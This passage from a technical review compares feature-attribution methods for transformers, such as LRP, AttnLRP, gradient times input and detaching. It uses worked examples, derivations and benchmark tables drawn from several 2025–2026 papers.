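| Gradient times input | 1.855 | 1.462 | 3.317 |
| Halving at the product, LRP slope for the SiLU | 0.731 | 0.731 | 1.462 |
| $\mathrm{SiLU}(u)$ held constant | 0 | 1.462 | 1.462 |
| $v$ and the sigmoid held constant | 1.462 | 0 | 1.462 |

The last three rows all sum to the output, so completeness can't decide between them.

With three or more factors, the halving rule also depends on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that computes $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(2,3,4)$, where the output is 24. If the network multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ first, the features get $(6,6,12)$. If it multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first, they get $(12,6,6)$. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give each feature 8 in both cases. Deep SHAP had earlier shown the same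 dependence on order.

You et al. also tested this on small attention networks for handwritten digits. They left out the softmax, so the three matrices in attention can be multiplied in either order without changing the output. The AttnLRP attributions for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79, whereas the Integrated Gradients attributions were identical.

### Attention weights depend on the input

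An attention block computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with every key, divides by a constant, and applies a softmax. This gives positive weights $p_i$ that sum to 1. The block's output for the token is the average of the values, weighted by $p_i$.

If the weights were constants, this would be a linear layer. But changing a token changes its key, which shifts weight towards or away from it. Suppose the query is fixed, and two tokens with single-number embeddings $x=(3,1)$ serve as their own keys and values. The output is

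$$y=p_1x_1+p_2x_2,\qquad p=\mathrm{softmax}(x_1,x_2)=(0.881,0.119),$$

which is 2.762. With the weights held constant, the attributions are $(2.642,0.119)$. Gradient times input gives $(3.272,-0.091)$. The second token's attribution is negative because increasing $x_2$ draws weight away from the larger value, which lowers the average by more than the increase in $x_2$ raises it.

The total of gradient times input is 3.182, which exceeds the output by 0.420. This excess is the covariance, under the weights $p$, between the tokens' scores before the softmax and their values. In a real attention block the query depends on the input too. Scaling all the embeddings by $a$ then multiplies the scores $q$ by $a^2$, and the excess doubles. The total that gradient times input passes back is

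$$\sum_j\bigl(y_j+2\,\mathrm{Cov}_j(q,x)\bigr)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j},$$

where $j$ runs over the tokens that the block updates and $\mathrm{Cov}_j$ uses the weights for token $j$. Ali and colleagues derive this equation for scores and embeddings with a mean of zero, but the scaling argument doesn't need that assumption. They point out that the covariance is unlikely to vanish, because the scores are a function of the embeddings.

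AttnLRP passes relevance through the softmax as well as through the values. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that its softmax rule is gradient times input for that step. In the two-token example, where the halving rule applies once, AttnLRP gives half of gradient times input, or $(1.636,-0.045)$. These sum to 1.591 instead of 2.762. The softmax rule doesn't conserve relevance, although You et al. describe it as doing so. If every score is zero, for instance, it passes nothing back. Arras and colleagues justify the loss by comparing it with the relevance that a bias absorbs, since a softmax gives nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero.

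### Detaching restores the identity

Deep learning libraries can treat a computed number as a constant when they calculate gradients. In PyTorch the command is `detach()`. It leaves the output unchanged but blocks the gradient. Ali and colleagues use it on the attention weights and on the standard deviation in LayerNorm, then run ordinary gradient times input. With square brackets around the detached quantities, the substitutions for a whole transformer are

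$$\frac{x}{[\,|x|\,]},\qquad \sum_i[p_i]\,x_i,\qquad z\left[\frac{h(z)}{z}\right],\qquad [u]\,v .$$

Arras and colleagues prove that the result equals LRP with a negligible stabilizer. The argument is the same as for the modified chain rule in the section on ReLU networks, except that the library now makes the modification by using the detached ratio $h(z)/z$ in place of the derivative. The same argument covers the attention weights and the normalization factor, because detaching them makes them constant weights too.

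AttnLRP can also be computed as gradient times input. Arras and colleagues replace each product $uv$ by $\tfrac12uv+[\tfrac12uv]$, which halves its gradient, and leave the softmax unchanged. Their version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software. It also contains no fractions, so it needs no stabilizer.

If we detach all but one of the input-dependent factors in every product, the modified network is a linear model, plus any intercept from the biases. The methods that agree on linear models therefore all give the LRP attributions when applied to this network with a zero baseline. This doesn't hold for AttnLRP, because its modified network still contains a softmax.

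The identity depends on detaching every nonlinear part. According to Arras and colleagues, early LRP programs for transformers, including that of Ali and colleagues, applied no rule to the activation functions in the MLP blocks. This makes no difference for ReLUs, but with other activations those programs mixed two kinds of slope. The identity also depends on the rule for additions. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, consider dividing relevance at a sum in proportion to the absolute values of its terms. For $3+(-1)$ this gives the terms 75% and 25% of the relevance, whereas the epsilon rule gives them 150% and −50%. A program that used the absolute-value rule at skip connections would not compute gradient times input for any network detached in the way described above.

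Biases still absorb relevance, which Ali and colleagues think probably explains why their relevance totals deviated slightly from the output. They treat the sum of a token's embedding and its position vector as the input. *Revisiting LRP* argues that transformer versions of LRP overlook the positional encoding and so violate conservation.

Ali and colleagues compared the rules by replacing every word of a film review with an "unknown" token, restoring the words in order of attribution, and recording the probability of the correct class. A higher average probability is better. Gradient times input scored 0.847. Detaching only the attention weights raised this to 0.855, detaching only the normalization raised it to 0.907, and detaching both gave 0.908. Detaching the normalization also accounted for most of the gain on their other text datasets, and on one of them detaching attention alone slightly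 lowered the score.

### Exact at one input

Golden used detaching to write whole language models as matrices. Each input token gets a matrix of derivatives of the detached network (the detached Jacobian). Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding up the products reproduces the model's output vector. Golden tested this on several model families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, with up to 70 billion parameters. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the typical error was about $10^{-6}$ of the variation in the output at 32-bit precision and about $10^{-3}$ at 16-bit. The ordinary Jacobian didn't reproduce the output.

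The small error confirms that the code works, but any correct implementation would produce it. When a network has no biases and consists only of linear steps with frozen coefficients, its output equals its Jacobian times the input. Freezing the other factor in every SwiGLU unit would change the attributions but reconstruct the output just as accurately.

A transformer's detached Jacobian reproduces the model's output only at the exact input, not in the region around it. Golden's paper acknowledges this, although its title calls the models "locally linear". In a bias-free ReLU network, the matrix that reproduces the output is the true derivative. The detached Jacobian of a transformer is not the model's derivative anywhere, except by coincidence, so it doesn't predict what happens when a word changes slightly.

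One objection to all methods that detach is that they explain a linear model the researcher has constructed, not the transformer. In the two-token example, the second token gets an attribution of 0.119 with the attention weights frozen, but removing it from the attention block raises the output from 2.762 to 3. Gradient times input gets the sign right because it includes the token's effect on the weights. A token can also matter only through its query, by determining which other tokens the block draws on. The rule of Ali and colleagues gives the token no relevance for this.

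*Playing the Network Backward* says that attributions with frozen attention explain the network conditioned on its actual attention pattern. This is reasonable for finding where the content of the output came from, given how the blocks weighted the tokens. Freezing the attention weights also helped in a test on an image transformer, where letting gradients flow through the attention blocks lowered the paper's localization score from 0.711 to 0.624. But that score rewards attributions that fall on the object in the picture, so it isn't evidence about the effect of changing the input. Finding out what would happen without a certain word requires removing the word or using a method that accounts for changes in attention.

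### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues compared the methods on subject-verb agreement, where the subject should determine the verb form. After "the keys to the cabinet", a language model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", because the subject is "keys". They used about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences, each with at least one misleading noun like "cabinet" between subject and verb, and computed attributions for the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. The table shows how often the subject was among the two tokens with the highest attributions, counting only sentences where the model predicted the correct verb form.

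| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| LRP, attention weights detached | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| Size of the raw gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

Random scores do worse on BERT because its inputs are longer. On GPT-2 small, unmodified gradient times input did slightly worse than chance.

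These success rates also put a lower limit on how often the methods disagree. On Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP found the subject in 88.4% of sentences and gradient times input in 36.5%, so their top two tokens differed in at least 51.9% of sentences. On a bias-free ReLU network, the corresponding methods would have given identical numbers.

AttnLRP did much better than LRP with detached attention weights on Llama and BERT, but worse on both sizes of GPT-2. ALTI-Logit, which also freezes attention, did best of all on GPT-2 small, at 0.867, but only matched detached LRP on Llama-3.2-1B. Arras and colleagues can't explain why the results differ between model families, whose components are similar. The test assumes that the models rely on the subject. The misleading nouns make this plausible, but a model could also get the grammatical number from another word, such as "these".

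### Removing one word at a time

On a linear model, LRP equals occlusion with a zero baseline (leave-one-out). You et al. tested how closely the two agree in BERT on two film review datasets, SST and IMDB. They removed one token at a time by masking it in the attention blocks, then correlated the changes in the logit with each method's attributions.

| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, attention weights detached | 0.52 | 0.26 |
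| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

Freezing the attention weights gives the better match on SST, which is surprising because removing a token does change the weights. You et al. suggest that the cause is AttnLRP's softmax rule, which extrapolates from the slope at the input, and that removing a token is too large a change for this to work well. When they froze attention in one layer at a time, the gains were largest in the middle and later layers. But freezing attention also removes the halving at the product of weights and values, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax rule.

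The near-zero results for Integrated Gradients may be partly an artefact of how You et al. rescaled each set of attributions to sum to 1. If they divided by the signed sum, a negative total would flip the sign of every attribution and reverse that example's correlation.

Leave-one-out isn't necessarily the right standard either. You et al. also removed many tokens in succession, starting with either the most or the least important, and measured the gap between the resulting outputs. On IMDB, the gap was 3.14 for leave-one-out rankings, 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for detached LRP. Long reviews contain repetition, so leave-one-out probably underrates redundant words, just as occlusion underrated redundant pixels in tests by Ancona et al.

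### Checking the totals in vision transformers

Many vision transformers progressively merge neighbouring patches or use forms of attention that need less compute, and AttnLRP has no published rules for some of these steps. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a program uses ordinary gradients for those steps instead. They divided the sum of the attributions by the logit, so a ratio of 1 means the two are equal, and also checked how often the highest-scoring pixel lay on the object.

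| Network | AttnLRP: on object | AttnLRP: total | HiLRP: on object | HiLRP: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

The zeros come from normalization layers that the program failed to detach, as in the example of $w\cdot x/|x|$. The heatmaps still looked reasonable and gave no sign of the fault, because positive and negative attributions that cancel can have a clear peak. On EfficientViT-B2 the peak was on the object in 93% of images, but this test is easy to pass because the objects are large and central.

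HiLRP, proposed by Nishankar and colleagues, sorts every operation in a vision transformer into four types, each with one rule: linear maps, products, normalizations or gates, and rearrangements. The rules for products and normalizations use detaching, with attention weights held constant. The software stops if any normalization layer runs without its rule. This check is sensible because a single missed layer can cancel the total without causing an error.

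Nishankar and colleagues call the results "conservation-valid", but the totals, between 0.13 and 0.77, seem too low for that label. They attribute the shortfall to the gamma rule, which they use in convolutions and patch embeddings to reduce noise in the heatmaps. In a separate comparison, holding the attention weights constant retained 0.82 of the total, while AttnLRP's softmax rule retained 0.29. On a standard vision transformer, though, the softmax rule put the heatmap's peak on the object more often.

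Arras and colleagues suggest a stricter check, which applies to a network of linear layers and detached factors. With all the biases set to zero, the LRP attributions should sum exactly to the logit. This would reveal a missing rule or a stray stabilizer, but not a questionable choice of which factor to detach.

Nishankar and colleagues also compared the attributions with Shapley values for image segments, which they estimated by sampling. On three networks, the rank correlation with these values was between 0.42 and 0.53 for HiLRP and between 0.19 and 0.28 for Integrated Gradients. HiLRP therefore ranked the segments more like the Shapley values did, but the rankings still often differed.
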